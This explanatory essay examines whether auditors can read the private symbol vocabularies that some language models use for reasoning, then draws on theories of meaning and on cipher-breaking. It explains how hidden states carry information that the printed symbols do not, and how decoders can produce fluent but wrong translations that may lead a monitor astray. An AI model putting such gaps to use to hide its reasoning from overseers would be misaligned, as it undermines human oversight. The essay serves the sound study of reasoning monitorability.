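In the first round of training, the symbols are random, so they carry no information about the English reasoning except its rough length. The symbols' positions are the only route from that reasoning to the answer, so if any other information reaches the answer, it must be in the hidden states at those positions.

Ramji and colleagues express the limit on this route as an inequality:

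I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z),

where C is the English reasoning, Y the answer, X the question, Z the printed symbols and H the hidden states at the symbols' positions. The left side is the information that the answer contains about the English reasoning, and the right side is the information that the hidden states contain about it. Both are for an observer who already knows X and Z, so they count only what the question and the printed symbols don't reveal. If the printed symbols were the only link, both sides would be zero.

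The hidden states can hold far more information than the symbols. In Qwen3-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and there is one for every layer at every position. At 16 bits per number, a single hidden state takes up 65,536 bits, about 85 times the 768-bit limit for the whole printed string. Much of that capacity surely goes unused, but the 768-bit limit clearly doesn't apply to the information the model can use from the symbols' positions when it answers.

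After training, the model no longer has any English reasoning to attend to, so its hidden states depend only on the question, the symbols and the model's weights. An auditor who has all three can recompute the hidden states, but a log of the symbols alone is not enough.

The printed symbols do limit reasoning that requires a long chain of calculations, each needing the result of the one before. A model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so such a chain must at some point pass through the printed symbols, which carry at most 6 bits each. Calculations that the model can do side by side need not appear in the symbols at all.

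In a follow-up post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo wrote that analyses of potential misuse should inform how developers deploy such systems. In their paper, they also suggest that people who want to monitor a model's reasoning could study the symbols. The hidden states limit what they could learn from the symbols alone.

### Symbols made by compressing English

Other researchers build the private vocabulary from existing English reasoning, using the vector quantisation described earlier for images and sound. Each symbol is therefore linked to English text from the start, and a decoder can try to translate it.

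In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to turn every 16 tokens of text into one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder to rebuild the text from the codes and the question. They then trained language models on reasoning in which codes replaced up to the first 256 tokens and the rest stayed in English. Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters averaged 37.9% on seven mathematics tests after training on this mixture, compared with 33.4% after training on English alone, and its responses were about a tenth shorter.

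When the codes replaced all the English reasoning, the average fell to 15.0%. Su and colleagues suggest that the remaining English helps the model connect the new codes to the language it already knows. Abstract Chain-of-Thought performs well with no English in its reasoning, so English is not essential. But the two studies used different models, training data and tests, and only Ramji's team added reinforcement learning.

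Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns, and argue that the decoder reduces them by turning codes back into readable text. But the decoder can only partly recover the text. A code carries at most 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 passages, and far more passages of 16 tokens are possible, so each code has to stand for many, and the decoder fills in the details using the question. An auditor could therefore get a fluent passage that reflects what people usually write about such a question rather than what the model worked out. The translation also depends on the language model using each code the same way the encoder did.

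### Codes for addition and subtraction

*CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) assigns one code to each step of reasoning. It first converts each step of an English solution into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracts the average vector for that question. This removes much of what the steps have in common, such as whether the question is about bananas or shoes. It then quantises what remains. The language model learns to write a short sequence of these codes, with brief results in ordinary text between them where needed.

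To interpret the codes, the researchers looked at the steps that each frequent code covered. Code 16 covered additions, such as "$40 (coat) + $30 (shoes) = $70", code 3 covered subtractions, and code 23 covered both multiplication and division. These descriptions are more informative than a letter such as F, but they only describe how the encoder sorted English sentences. An auditor could test whether the language model uses the codes in the same way by replacing code 16 with code 3 in the model's own reasoning and checking whether it subtracts instead of adding.

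The codes also leave out most of the content. The main experiments used at most 256 codes, so each one carries no more than 8 bits and can't specify which numbers to add. The short results in ordinary text can supply those numbers, and removing most of these results lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 16.5 points from 71.2%. Yet Lee and colleagues observed that the codes alone were enough for a correct answer in more than 70% of examples. In arithmetic problems where the codes are enough, the printed trace might be equivalent to "multiply, then add", while the numbers stay in the question and the hidden states.

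Lee and colleagues also provide some evidence on redundancy. They measured the cosine similarity between the language model's vectors for different codes:

| Codes in the vocabulary | Pairs of codes | Highest similarity | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 496 | 0.756 | 0.009 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 0.842 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 0.919 | 0.010 |
| 2,048 | 2,096,128 | 0.939 | 0.007 |

They conclude that very large vocabularies may contain redundant codes. That is plausible, but the highest similarity describes a single pair, and a close pair is more likely to turn up among two million. The average hardly changes, so the figures don't show how many codes have a near-synonym. Only a substitution test could show whether the closest codes also have similar effects.

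### A decoder that gets the story wrong

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn English reasoning into an image of the text, compress the image with an encoder designed for reading documents, and quantise the result with a vocabulary of 10,000 codes. Accuracy improved as they raised the number of codes from 2,500 to 10,000, but levelled off between 10,000 and 40,000. They attribute the plateau partly to codes that the system rarely used.

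The procedure for building the vocabulary probably encourages near-synonyms. It adds random noise to each vector before finding the nearest code, so the same vector can get different neighbouring codes at different times. The decoder has to rebuild the same text from any of them, so it learns to treat neighbouring codes alike.

The resulting traces are extremely short. On GSM8K, a model with four billion parameters scored 63.3% with an average of 6.5 codes, against 81.2% with 127 tokens of English. Chang and colleagues argue that their codes are also easier to interpret than continuous vectors, though *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that continuous vectors often encode the correct reasoning steps too. A separate decoder, trained alongside the language model, translates the codes into English. In the published examples, the model's final answers are correct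 but the translations contain errors:

- A runner covers 540 metres a week, but the translation has 540 miles.
- A worker called Eliza becomes Ethan.
- Two people share 90 slices of pizza and get 45 each. The translation finishes with "45 people at the party".
- A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers that it will make money after one year. The translation multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12.

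Chang and colleagues regard the wrong names and units as minor because the arithmetic is still right. That is fair for the runner and Eliza examples, but in the lemon tree example the translated calculation uses the wrong quantities and doesn't lead to the answer. Either the decoder mistranslated the codes, or the model reached the answer by some route that the codes don't record. An auditor couldn't tell which from the translation alone. Even a wrong name could matter in other uses, for example if an auditor wanted to know whose account a model planned to access.

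The researchers train the model to write codes that translate into useful text. During reinforcement learning, a second model receives the question and the translation, and the first model gets a bonus if the second one finds the right answer. The bonus raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. But because the second model also has the question, it may find the answer despite errors in the translation. The bonus therefore doesn't ensure that the translation is accurate.

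## What gives a learned symbol its meaning

A translation of a code can be wrong only if the code means something. An auditor has no dictionary or native speaker to consult, so checking a translation requires an account of what makes a symbol mean one thing rather than another. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several accounts, which differ on when two symbols have the same meaning.

### Convention

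The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that language could rest on convention, because he thought conventions were agreements and people would have needed a language to make the first one. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis replied that conventions can arise without any agreement. For example, local telephone calls in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well if enough people had started following it.

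By Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if

1. everyone conforms to it,
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform, and
3. everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do, because they need to coordinate and anyone who deviated alone would do worse.

The code in the game with a ball and four cups is a regularity of this kind. The sender emits 3 when the ball is in the north, and the receiver picks north when it gets a 3. On this account, two symbols have the same meaning if senders use them in the same state and receivers respond to them with the same act.

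Synonyms complicate the third condition. If 3 and 7 both lead the receiver to pick north, a sender that always emits 3 would do just as well by switching to 7, so "emit 3 for north" is not a convention. "Emit 3 or 7 for north" does meet the condition, because any other symbol would lose the round. Lewis allows for this kind of freedom, noting that speakers of Welsh follow a convention even though it lets them say many different things.

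The second condition is harder to apply to machines, since a small network may have nothing we would call an expectation. According to the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Lewis's model had limited influence on naturalistic philosophy partly because it assumes rational agents with thoughts.

### Changes in probability

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, does not rely on that assumption. He asks what information a symbol carries rather than what it means, a question that applies equally to people, monkeys and bacteria. A symbol carries information about the state if it changes the probabilities of the states, and about the act if it changes the probabilities of the receiver's acts.

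*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* sets out the formulas. The content of a symbol m is a list with one entry for each state s:

log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

An entry is positive if the symbol makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. The quantity of information is the average of the entries, weighted by the probabilities after the symbol arrives:

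Σ P(s | m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

For example, take four equally likely states and two symbols, A and B. Symbol A makes state 1 certain, while symbol B makes it 85% likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any symbol | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Probability after A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Content of A | 2 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 2 bits |
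| Probability after B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Content of B | 1.77 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 | 1.15 bits |

For A, the only state with nonzero probability contributes 1 × 2 = 2 bits. For B, the sum is 0.85 × 1.77 − 3 × 0.05 × 2.32 = 1.15 bits.

To match the state, the receiver should choose act 1 after either symbol. If it performs the four acts equally often overall, both symbols carry 2 bits about the act. A and B therefore have the same effect but different content about the state. This difference can matter if the payoffs change. Suppose a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and the receiver may also decline to choose. Acting on A still earns 1 point, but acting on B loses half a point on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5), so the receiver should decline after B.

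Symbols with different meanings can carry the same quantity of information. A symbol that makes state 2 certain carries 2 bits, just as A does. To mean the same thing, two symbols must have matching lists, which is the "same cause" definition of synonymy from earlier. But the lists exaggerate small differences. If A were wrong in 0.3% of cases, with the errors spread evenly over the other states, three of its entries would rise from minus infinity to about −8, although the information it carries would fall only from 2 bits to 1.97.

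Skyrms presents informational content as a generalisation of an older idea, that a statement's content is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Symbol A fits the older idea because it rules out every state except one. Symbol B rules out no states, so it would have no content on the older view, even though it is informative.

A code can carry as much information as possible about both states and acts and still fail. If the receiver always picked the cup opposite the ball, each symbol would carry 2 bits about the ball and 2 bits about the pick, but the players would lose every round. Skyrms therefore adds a test of success, by which the sender transmits its information perfectly if the receiver acts as it would after seeing the state itself.

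### Use and context

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that, in many cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Linguists such as Zellig Harris developed a narrower idea, that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This "same company" definition of synonymy suits language models, which learn about words mostly from the surrounding text.

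This account is close to Lewis's if use includes the states in which a sender emits a symbol and the acts that follow, but it misses much of the meaning if use includes only the other symbols. Skyrms points out that the payoff stays the same if the sender and receiver swap a code's symbols in the same way. If we swapped the symbols for north and south in the cup game, a log of the symbols alone would have the same statistics as before, so we could not tell from it which symbols meant north.

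### Grounding in perception

The psychologist Stevan Harnad made a similar objection to the idea that symbols can get their meaning from other symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, and adding all of Chinese literature would not help. Codebreakers succeed at a task that looks similar, he says, because they already know a language and know about the world.

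In Harnad's proposed solution, the most basic symbols are names for categories that a system has learned to recognise with its senses. Harnad uses "discrimination" for noticing that two animals look different, which we can do without knowing what either of them is. Naming a category also requires identification, which means giving the same name to every horse and to nothing else. To do this, a system needs a detector for the features that horses share. Once it can identify horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

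On this account, two basic symbols have the same meaning if they depend on the same detector. A name learned from examples and a name learned from a description can apply to the same things in every case the system has encountered and still differ in meaning. A horse painted with stripes fits the description of a zebra, but a detector trained on real zebras might reject it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's problem was originally about symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The symbols in the cup game don't have this problem, because training connects them to what the sender observes. But Harnad would still not say that they mean anything, because a set of names is only "an inert taxonomy" until the system can combine the names into statements.

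The private vocabularies of language models are a harder case. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the problem for models that learn from text, arguing that text alone is ungrounded because written words are symbols too. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. A symbol that a text-only model invents for its own reasoning could have indirect grounding at best.

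In practice, an auditor needs to know what such symbols reveal about the system's situation and its next act, and Skyrms's measure captures this directly. The auditor need not decide whether the symbols have meaning in Harnad's sense. Harnad says that grounding is a problem for models of the mind and that AI systems can perform well without it.

### Success without human categories

A code can work perfectly without using any category that a person would recognise. The clearest early demonstration is the experiment with random noise mentioned at the start. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained agents on pairs of photographs from 463 categories, using a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In one version of the game, both agents received the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver got different photographs of the same two categories, for example another beaver and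 another bayonet. This was supposed to force the agents to communicate about beavers and bayonets rather than about details of one picture. The researchers then tested both pairs of agents on all three kinds of input:

| Success rate (chance is 50%) | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Trained on different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

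The agents' internal vectors also suggest that the symbols did not stand for categories such as beavers. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared how similar pairs of pictures were in each agent and in the image-recognition network that supplied the agents' input. After training on the same photographs, the two agents had almost the same pattern of similarities (a correlation of 0.98), but it matched the network's much less closely (0.33). Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the network and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the network and 0.94 in the sender.

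In a further test, the researchers kept each pair of noise inputs the same and changed only which one was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that the symbols described a comparison between the two inputs, such as "the target is the one with more of this property". In Harnad's terms, the agents had learned to discriminate between inputs but not to identify them.

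The training task may explain this. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) compares two tasks. In discrimination, the receiver picks the sender's input out of several candidates. In reconstruction, it rebuilds the input from the message alone, and its penalty is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The paper calls a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two inputs chosen at random.

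A small example shows why the tasks differ. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, all equally likely, and the sender has two messages. It could group similar numbers, as {0, 1} and {10, 11}, or dissimilar ones, as {0, 11} and {1, 10}.

- In reconstruction, the receiver does best to answer with the average of the group. With similar numbers together, it answers 0.5 or 10.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.25. With the other grouping, it answers 5.5 every time and has an error of 25.25, the same as with no message.
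- In discrimination with one randomly drawn alternative, the message settles the choice unless both candidates belong to the same group. This happens half the time, and the receiver then has to guess. It succeeds in 75% of rounds with either grouping.

Ben Zion and colleagues prove that, for receivers that can learn any rule, every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent, as long as consistent codes are possible. In discrimination with independently drawn candidates, the best possible score with such receivers depends only on how often the sender uses each message, so even a random assignment of inputs to messages can be optimal.

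They also trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and of handwritten digits, and measured how much the inputs behind each message varied. For comparison, they reassigned the inputs to messages at random while keeping the size of each group:

| Pictures | Training task | Correct among 41 candidates | Variance within a message | Variance after random reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 |
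| Shapes | Discrimination | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 |
| Digits | Discrimination | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 |

Training on reconstruction roughly halved the variance for shapes and cut it by 64% for digits. Training on discrimination cut it by 18% for shapes and 31% for digits, so those codes were not arbitrary, although the theory allowed them to be. For shapes, the agents that were better at picking out the right picture had the less consistent code. These results depend on distance between inputs reflecting similarity in meaning, which Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful for raw pixels.

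Semantic consistency tests for bad homonyms and doesn't penalize synonyms. The researchers intended this, because people can describe one picture with several captions, so inputs with different messages need not differ. Topographic similarity, an older and widely used score, checks whether distances between messages match distances between inputs for every pair. Synonyms can lower that score because they give similar inputs dissimilar messages.

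### Success without a shared code

Two agents can also succeed every time while using the same symbols in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied a game with two states, red and green, and two acts, opening or closing a switch. The agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender can't see the receiver's act, and neither agent knows in advance which act suits which colour. They learn only from the symbols and the reward. If red calls for opening the switch, two agents X and Y can settle on this code:

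| Sender | State | Symbol | Receiver's act | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | red | 1 | Y opens | yes |
| X | green | 2 | Y closes | yes |
| Y | red | 2 | X opens | yes |
| Y | green | 1 | X closes | yes |

Agent X sends 1 for red, but when it receives a 1, it takes the action that suits green. Nothing corrects this mismatch, because X never receives its own messages and learns sending and receiving separately. In 1,000 runs with two agents, the reward always reached its maximum. In about 40% of runs, the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same symbol, and in another 40% it never did.

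The problem appeared when a third agent joined. Pairs that used the symbols the same way could soon communicate with the newcomer, but pairs that used them in opposite ways could not. With the code in the table, a newcomer would have to open the switch when X emits 1 and close it when Y does, but it cannot respond differently to each sender. For the same reason, three agents that all interact from the start almost always develop a shared code. By the end of training, they misunderstood each other in only 2% of rounds. Kondylidis and colleagues found that three or four agents were not enough for a shared code if some pairs never interacted.

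By Lewis's definition, X and Y have two conventions, one for each direction, and both work, so "misunderstanding" is arguably too strong a word. But an auditor who pooled the messages without noting who sent them would find that symbol 1 went with red half the time and green the other half. The symbol would seem to carry no information, even though every exchange succeeded.

Success also doesn't show that a receiver understands the parts of a message. In the earlier "red dress" example, when the new word "rouge" replaced "red", the receiver no longer understood "dress" either. LaCroix argues in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* that syntax alone cannot produce compositional meaning in signalling games. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* replies that the problem is the standard receiver, which keeps one urn for each complete pair of words and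 so cannot learn about single words.

The paper's simplest alternative is a receiver with one urn for each word. After training, the urn for "dress" contains marbles for the red dress and the blue dress, and the urn for "red" contains marbles for the red dress and the red suit. About half the marbles in the two urns are for the red dress, and a quarter each are for the blue dress and the red suit. A random draw would be wrong about half the time, so the model adds a function that strongly favours the most common marble. When "rouge" replaces "red", the urn for "dress" still narrows four outfits to two, and the receiver loses about half a bit on average instead of a whole bit.

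A more general receiver tracks both single words and pairs. How much information it loses depends on what it assumes about a new word. It loses one bit if it treats every combination with "rouge" as completely new, but half a bit if it assumes that "rouge" has no bearing on what it has learned about "dress".

All these receivers can learn to respond correctly to the four original messages, so an auditor who tested only those messages could not tell whether "dress" had a meaning of its own.

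### Quine's argument

Quine argued that some questions about translation have no answer at all. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist working on a language that no outsider has ever translated. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The only facts that bear on meaning are speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways, such as accepting or rejecting a sentence in a given situation.
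2. A translation manual is therefore correct if it fits all of those dispositions.
3. The dispositions connect some whole sentences to situations, but they don't connect single words to objects. Speakers accept "Gavagai" when a rabbit is present. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life.
4. To separate these readings, the linguist has to ask further questions, such as whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The linguist must also translate the word for "same", and can choose a translation that cancels out the difference.
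5. So two manuals can fit every disposition and still give incompatible translations.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation manual is right. This claim is stronger than saying that the linguist lacks evidence, since more evidence of the same kind would never decide the matter.

An auditor of a machine has more evidence than the first premise allows. The auditor can put the sender in any state, give the receiver any symbol, and read or change the vectors in between. Quine would still have objected, because he held that translation would remain indeterminate even if we knew every physical fact. Internal vectors also carry no labels and need interpretation themselves. But each vector has causes and effects that the auditor can test, so unlike the reader of Harnad's dictionary, the auditor isn't limited to explaining symbols with other symbols.

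Intervention rules out many translations but sometimes leaves several. In the cup game, symbol 3 could mean "the ball is in the north", "the ball is not in the south, east or west", or "pick north". All three fit the ordinary rounds. Adding a fifth cup in the northeast can distinguish the first two, because the sender would use 3 for a ball there only under the second meaning. But the result may show how the network responds to an unfamiliar input rather than what 3 meant before.

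Whether the auditor can tell "the ball is in the north" from "pick north" depends on how the receiver works. Some receivers take a second input that gives the rule of the game. If the rule changes to "pick the cup opposite the ball" and the receiver now responds to 3 by picking south, it was treating 3 as a report about the ball, but if it still picks north, it was treating 3 as an instruction. A receiver that is only a table from symbols to picks contains nothing that could favour either reading, so Quine's conclusion seems right in that case, even with full access.

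Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise experiments narrowed the possible meanings of trained networks' symbols in the same way. Testing the agents on noise ruled out "beaver" as a translation, and changing the target ruled out any fixed property of a single picture. That left some comparison of low-level visual properties, which the researchers called "inscrutable". More experiments might identify these properties, so the meaning is uncertain for lack of evidence, and this is not yet a case of Quine's indeterminacy.

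If two translations predict the same result for every possible experiment, they also predict the same behaviour, so an auditor can use either. The greater risk comes from translations that differ only in untested situations, as with the receivers that all interpreted "red dress" correctly but differed on "rouge dress".

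## Why near-synonyms make an unknown code harder to read

Most translation problems come from a lack of evidence, not from Quine's indeterminacy, and near-synonyms leave less evidence for each symbol. Suppose a code expresses 32 equally common meanings, and an auditor wants to see each symbol about 30 times before writing its dictionary entry. The auditor needs a log of about 960 symbol occurrences (32 × 30) if each meaning has one symbol, and about 7,680 (256 × 30) if each has eight equally common symbols.

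Thirty sightings is a modest standard, because if the receiver picks north after half of them, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

Symbols are rarely equally common, and uneven use means a reader needs a much longer log. Under Zipf's law, the symbol of rank r makes up 1/(6.12 × r) of the log, where 6.12 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/256. The rarest of the 256 symbols then appears once in about 1,570 symbols, so a reader needs a log of about 47,000 symbols to see it 30 times. The most common symbol appears about 7,700 times in a log of that length.

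Evidence from context becomes sparse even faster as the number of symbols grows. A code with 32 symbols has 32² = 1,024 possible pairs of neighbours, while one with 256 symbols has 65,536. A log of 7,680 symbols contains only 7,679 neighbouring pairs, so at least 88% of the larger code's possible pairs never appear in it.

### Deciding which symbols to merge

An auditor who knew which symbols were synonyms could pool their counts, and 960 symbols would be enough again. But 256 symbols make 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs, and only 32 × 28 = 896 of these are synonyms. Suppose a test recognises 90% of the synonym pairs and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It accepts about 806 synonym pairs and 317 false ones, so more than a quarter of the pairs it accepts are not synonyms.

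The false pairs cause more errors if the auditor merges everything they connect. Any two groups of eight have 64 pairs between them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among those pairs is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. With 32 groups, chains of false matches would almost certainly join the whole vocabulary into a single group. To expect fewer than one false match, the auditor needs an error rate below 1 in 31,744.

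Treating two symbols with different meanings as synonyms hides the difference in every later reading. Suppose a payment system uses 3 for "the customer has approved this payment" and 7 for "the customer has approved payments like this before". An auditor who translates both as "approved" can no longer pick out the payments that nobody approved.

Treating real synonyms as separate symbols causes a different problem. The auditor has less evidence about each one, so chance differences start to look like differences in meaning. If the receiver picks north half the time after each of eight synonyms, and the auditor has seen each one 30 times, the counts for north might easily run from 11 to 19. The auditor could then write eight different entries for one meaning.

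An auditor who mistakenly merges two symbols and keeps only the merged log can't undo the mistake, but more data can correct a mistaken split. Which mistake is worse also depends on the auditor's purpose. Merging freely is fine for getting a rough idea of what a system spends its time on, but not for finding a rare and harmful act.

### Differences that matter only in rare cases

Two symbols may have the same effect in all but one situation in a thousand. The average difference between them in the substitution test is then at most 0.001, so they count as near-synonyms by any ordinary standard. An auditor who tries both symbols in 100 random situations has a 90% chance of missing the exception. The auditor would need about 3,000 situations for a 95% chance of finding it, and about 2.7 million to test all 896 pairs of synonyms this thoroughly.

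Random testing is inefficient if the auditor can guess where a difference would matter. In the payment example, the obvious case to test is a customer who has approved earlier payments but not this one. The choice among eight interchangeable symbols may also depend on something else, in which case each symbol can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits that a gloss such as "approved" leaves out.

### Homophonic ciphers

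Cipher makers have deliberately used synonyms for centuries. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always becomes the same symbol, so the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E. A homophonic cipher gives some letters several symbols, called homophones. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) explain in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* that symbol counts become more even if common letters get more homophones. If E makes up 12% of a text and has 12 symbols used equally often, each one appears as often as the only symbol for a letter that makes up 1%.

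Claude Shannon worked out how much text a codebreaker needs in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). For a simple substitution cipher, the argument goes like this:

1. The key is a rearrangement of the alphabet. There are 26! of these, so the codebreaker starts with log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits of uncertainty.
2. A letter could carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits if all strings of letters were equally likely. In English it carries about 1.5 bits, by the usual estimate. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy of English.
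3. Only a fraction 2^(−3.2N) of all strings of N letters therefore makes sense as English. A wrong key turns the cipher into a more or less random string, which makes sense with that probability.
4. The expected number of wrong keys that produce sensible English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N). With 20 letters, this is about 22 million. With 28 letters, it is less than one.

The unicity distance is the text length at which the number of possible readings falls to one. It equals the uncertainty about the key divided by the redundancy per letter. Here it is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. With a shorter text, several readings may be possible. Lin (2024) points out in *Revisiting Unicity Distance* that the cipher XYZ could be CAT or DOG.

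Homophones increase the number of possible keys. With k symbols for each letter, there are (26k)! / (k!)²⁶ ways to assign symbols to letters:

| Symbols per letter | Size of vocabulary | Uncertainty about the key | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 88 bits | 28 letters |
| 2 | 52 | 200 bits | 62 letters |
| 3 | 78 | 315 bits | 98 letters |
| 8 | 208 | 909 bits | 284 letters |

These lengths are surprisingly short. With three symbols per letter, a codebreaker with 98 letters of text sees each symbol only 1.3 times on average, far fewer than the 30 in the earlier example. The formula assumes an ideal reader who can try every key and immediately recognise English, so a person who works from counts needs much more text.

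The formula is also only approximate. Lin limited the possible messages to passages from six known novels and found that 18 letters, fewer than the formula gives, were enough to identify more than 99% of them. A simple substitution keeps the pattern of repeated letters, so EYE and TOO can't become the same string, and a reader who knows the possible texts can search for the pattern. Homophones would weaken this method, since EYE might turn into three different symbols. For a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, the formula's estimate seems too low. It gives 1.5 letters, but Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, had expected about five from an example.

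The Zodiac Killer's ciphers show how much difficulty homophones add in practice. He sent newspapers a homophonic cipher of 408 symbols, which Donald and Bettye Harden, a couple who enjoyed puzzles, solved within days. A second cipher, of 340 symbols, went unsolved for 51 years because he had also rearranged the order of the letters. Von zur Gathen's *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* puts its unicity distance between 80 and 152 symbols. The lower figure allows only for the homophones, with a key of 296 bits, while the upper one also allows for the rearrangement and for errors. The message is more than twice as long as the upper figure, which supports the solution found by Oranchak and colleagues. A third cipher has only 13 symbols. According to Oranchak and colleagues, people have proposed many thousands of solutions to it, and there is generally no way to show that any of them is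 wrong.

Specialised software now breaks ordinary homophonic ciphers easily. It starts from a random key, makes a small change, and keeps the change if the deciphered text looks more like the expected language. After many thousands of these steps, the text is usually readable.

### How three researchers read the Copiale cipher

The Copiale cipher is a book of 105 pages and about 75,000 characters, which Stockholm University's *The Copiale Cipher* dates to around 1730. Knight, Megyesi and Schaefer (2011) describe how they deciphered it in *The Copiale Cipher*. The 16 pages they transcribed contain 10,840 characters and about 90 different symbols, so each symbol appears about 120 times on average. Even if each of the 90 symbols could stand for any letter, the key would have 423 bits and the unicity distance would be about 132 letters. They had about 80 times that much text and still went wrong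 twice.

Some of the symbols were ordinary Roman letters, so the researchers first guessed that these carried the message and the rest were padding. They tested the Roman letters against more than forty languages, and none fitted. Next they treated the whole text as a homophonic cipher and ran a program that had worked on an artificial example. It produced nonsense, though German fitted very slightly better than the other languages. The program probably failed because it assumed the wrong kind of key, as this cipher had symbols for spaces and for groups of letters. The unicity distance applies only if the codebreaker knows how the cipher works in general.

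The researchers made progress by counting which symbols came before and after each symbol, then grouping symbols with similar counts. The five vowels with a circumflex (â, ê, î, ô and û) had similar counts, which suggested that they all stood for the same German letter.

They used patterns in German to work out which letter the symbols stood for. In German text, C is nearly always followed by H, and one symbol in the cipher was nearly always followed by the same second symbol, so they guessed that this pair meant CH. The most common three-symbol sequence began with that pair, and CHT is common in German, which gave them a candidate for T. The five vowel symbols all turned out to mean E. Once they had found one symbol for I, they guessed that two others from the same group also meant I. Such guesses were "frequently correct", in their words, and soon gave them values for more than 50 symbols.

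Then they noticed a single Roman letter between the words CEREMONIE and DER. The plain Roman letters, more than 20 of them, were all synonyms for a space. Their first theory had been backwards, since the symbols they had dismissed as padding carried nearly all the message. Some symbols didn't stand for single letters. A colon doubled the consonant before it, and another symbol stood for SCH, which they worked out by finding GESELLSCHAFT ("society") in a dictionary.

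Eight large symbols remained unread. They appear to stand for people and organisations in the secret society whose initiation rite the book describes. In one passage, the bearer of one symbol asks a candidate whether he wants to become another. Knowing German spelling doesn't help with these symbols, because they aren't used to spell words.

### What a codebreaker knows that an auditor may not

Most symbols in a learned code are more like those eight than like the symbols for E. Codebreakers can reject a key that doesn't produce German, but an auditor may have no language to compare the result with. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) warns that learned codes can differ radically from human language in form or have no organisation at all.

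Shannon's formula divides by the redundancy, so the unicity distance grows without limit as the redundancy approaches zero. Suppose a code has 32 equally common meanings, each with one symbol, and the meanings occur in random order. There are 32! ways to match symbols to meanings, or about 118 bits of uncertainty, and a log of the symbols alone would never reduce that uncertainty. A real system's messages usually have some regularities, but these help only a reader who knows which regularities to expect in the meanings.

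In other ways the auditor may be better off than a codebreaker. Knight and his co-authors could not ask the book's author what a symbol meant, but an auditor may be able to record the sender's state when it emits each symbol. If the code has no homonyms or errors, and its meanings are states the auditor can recognise, the auditor then needs to see a symbol only once to learn its meaning. If symbols arrive at random and are equally common, the auditor must observe about 130 on average to see all 32 symbols of a code without synonyms, and about 1,570 to see all 256 of a code with eight per meaning, so the synonyms make this simple task about 12 times as long.

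### Are homonyms worse?

One might therefore object that synonyms are not a serious obstacle. They make the dictionary longer, but someone who has the complete dictionary can read every message with certainty, and a reader who can group the synonyms doesn't need the longer dictionary.

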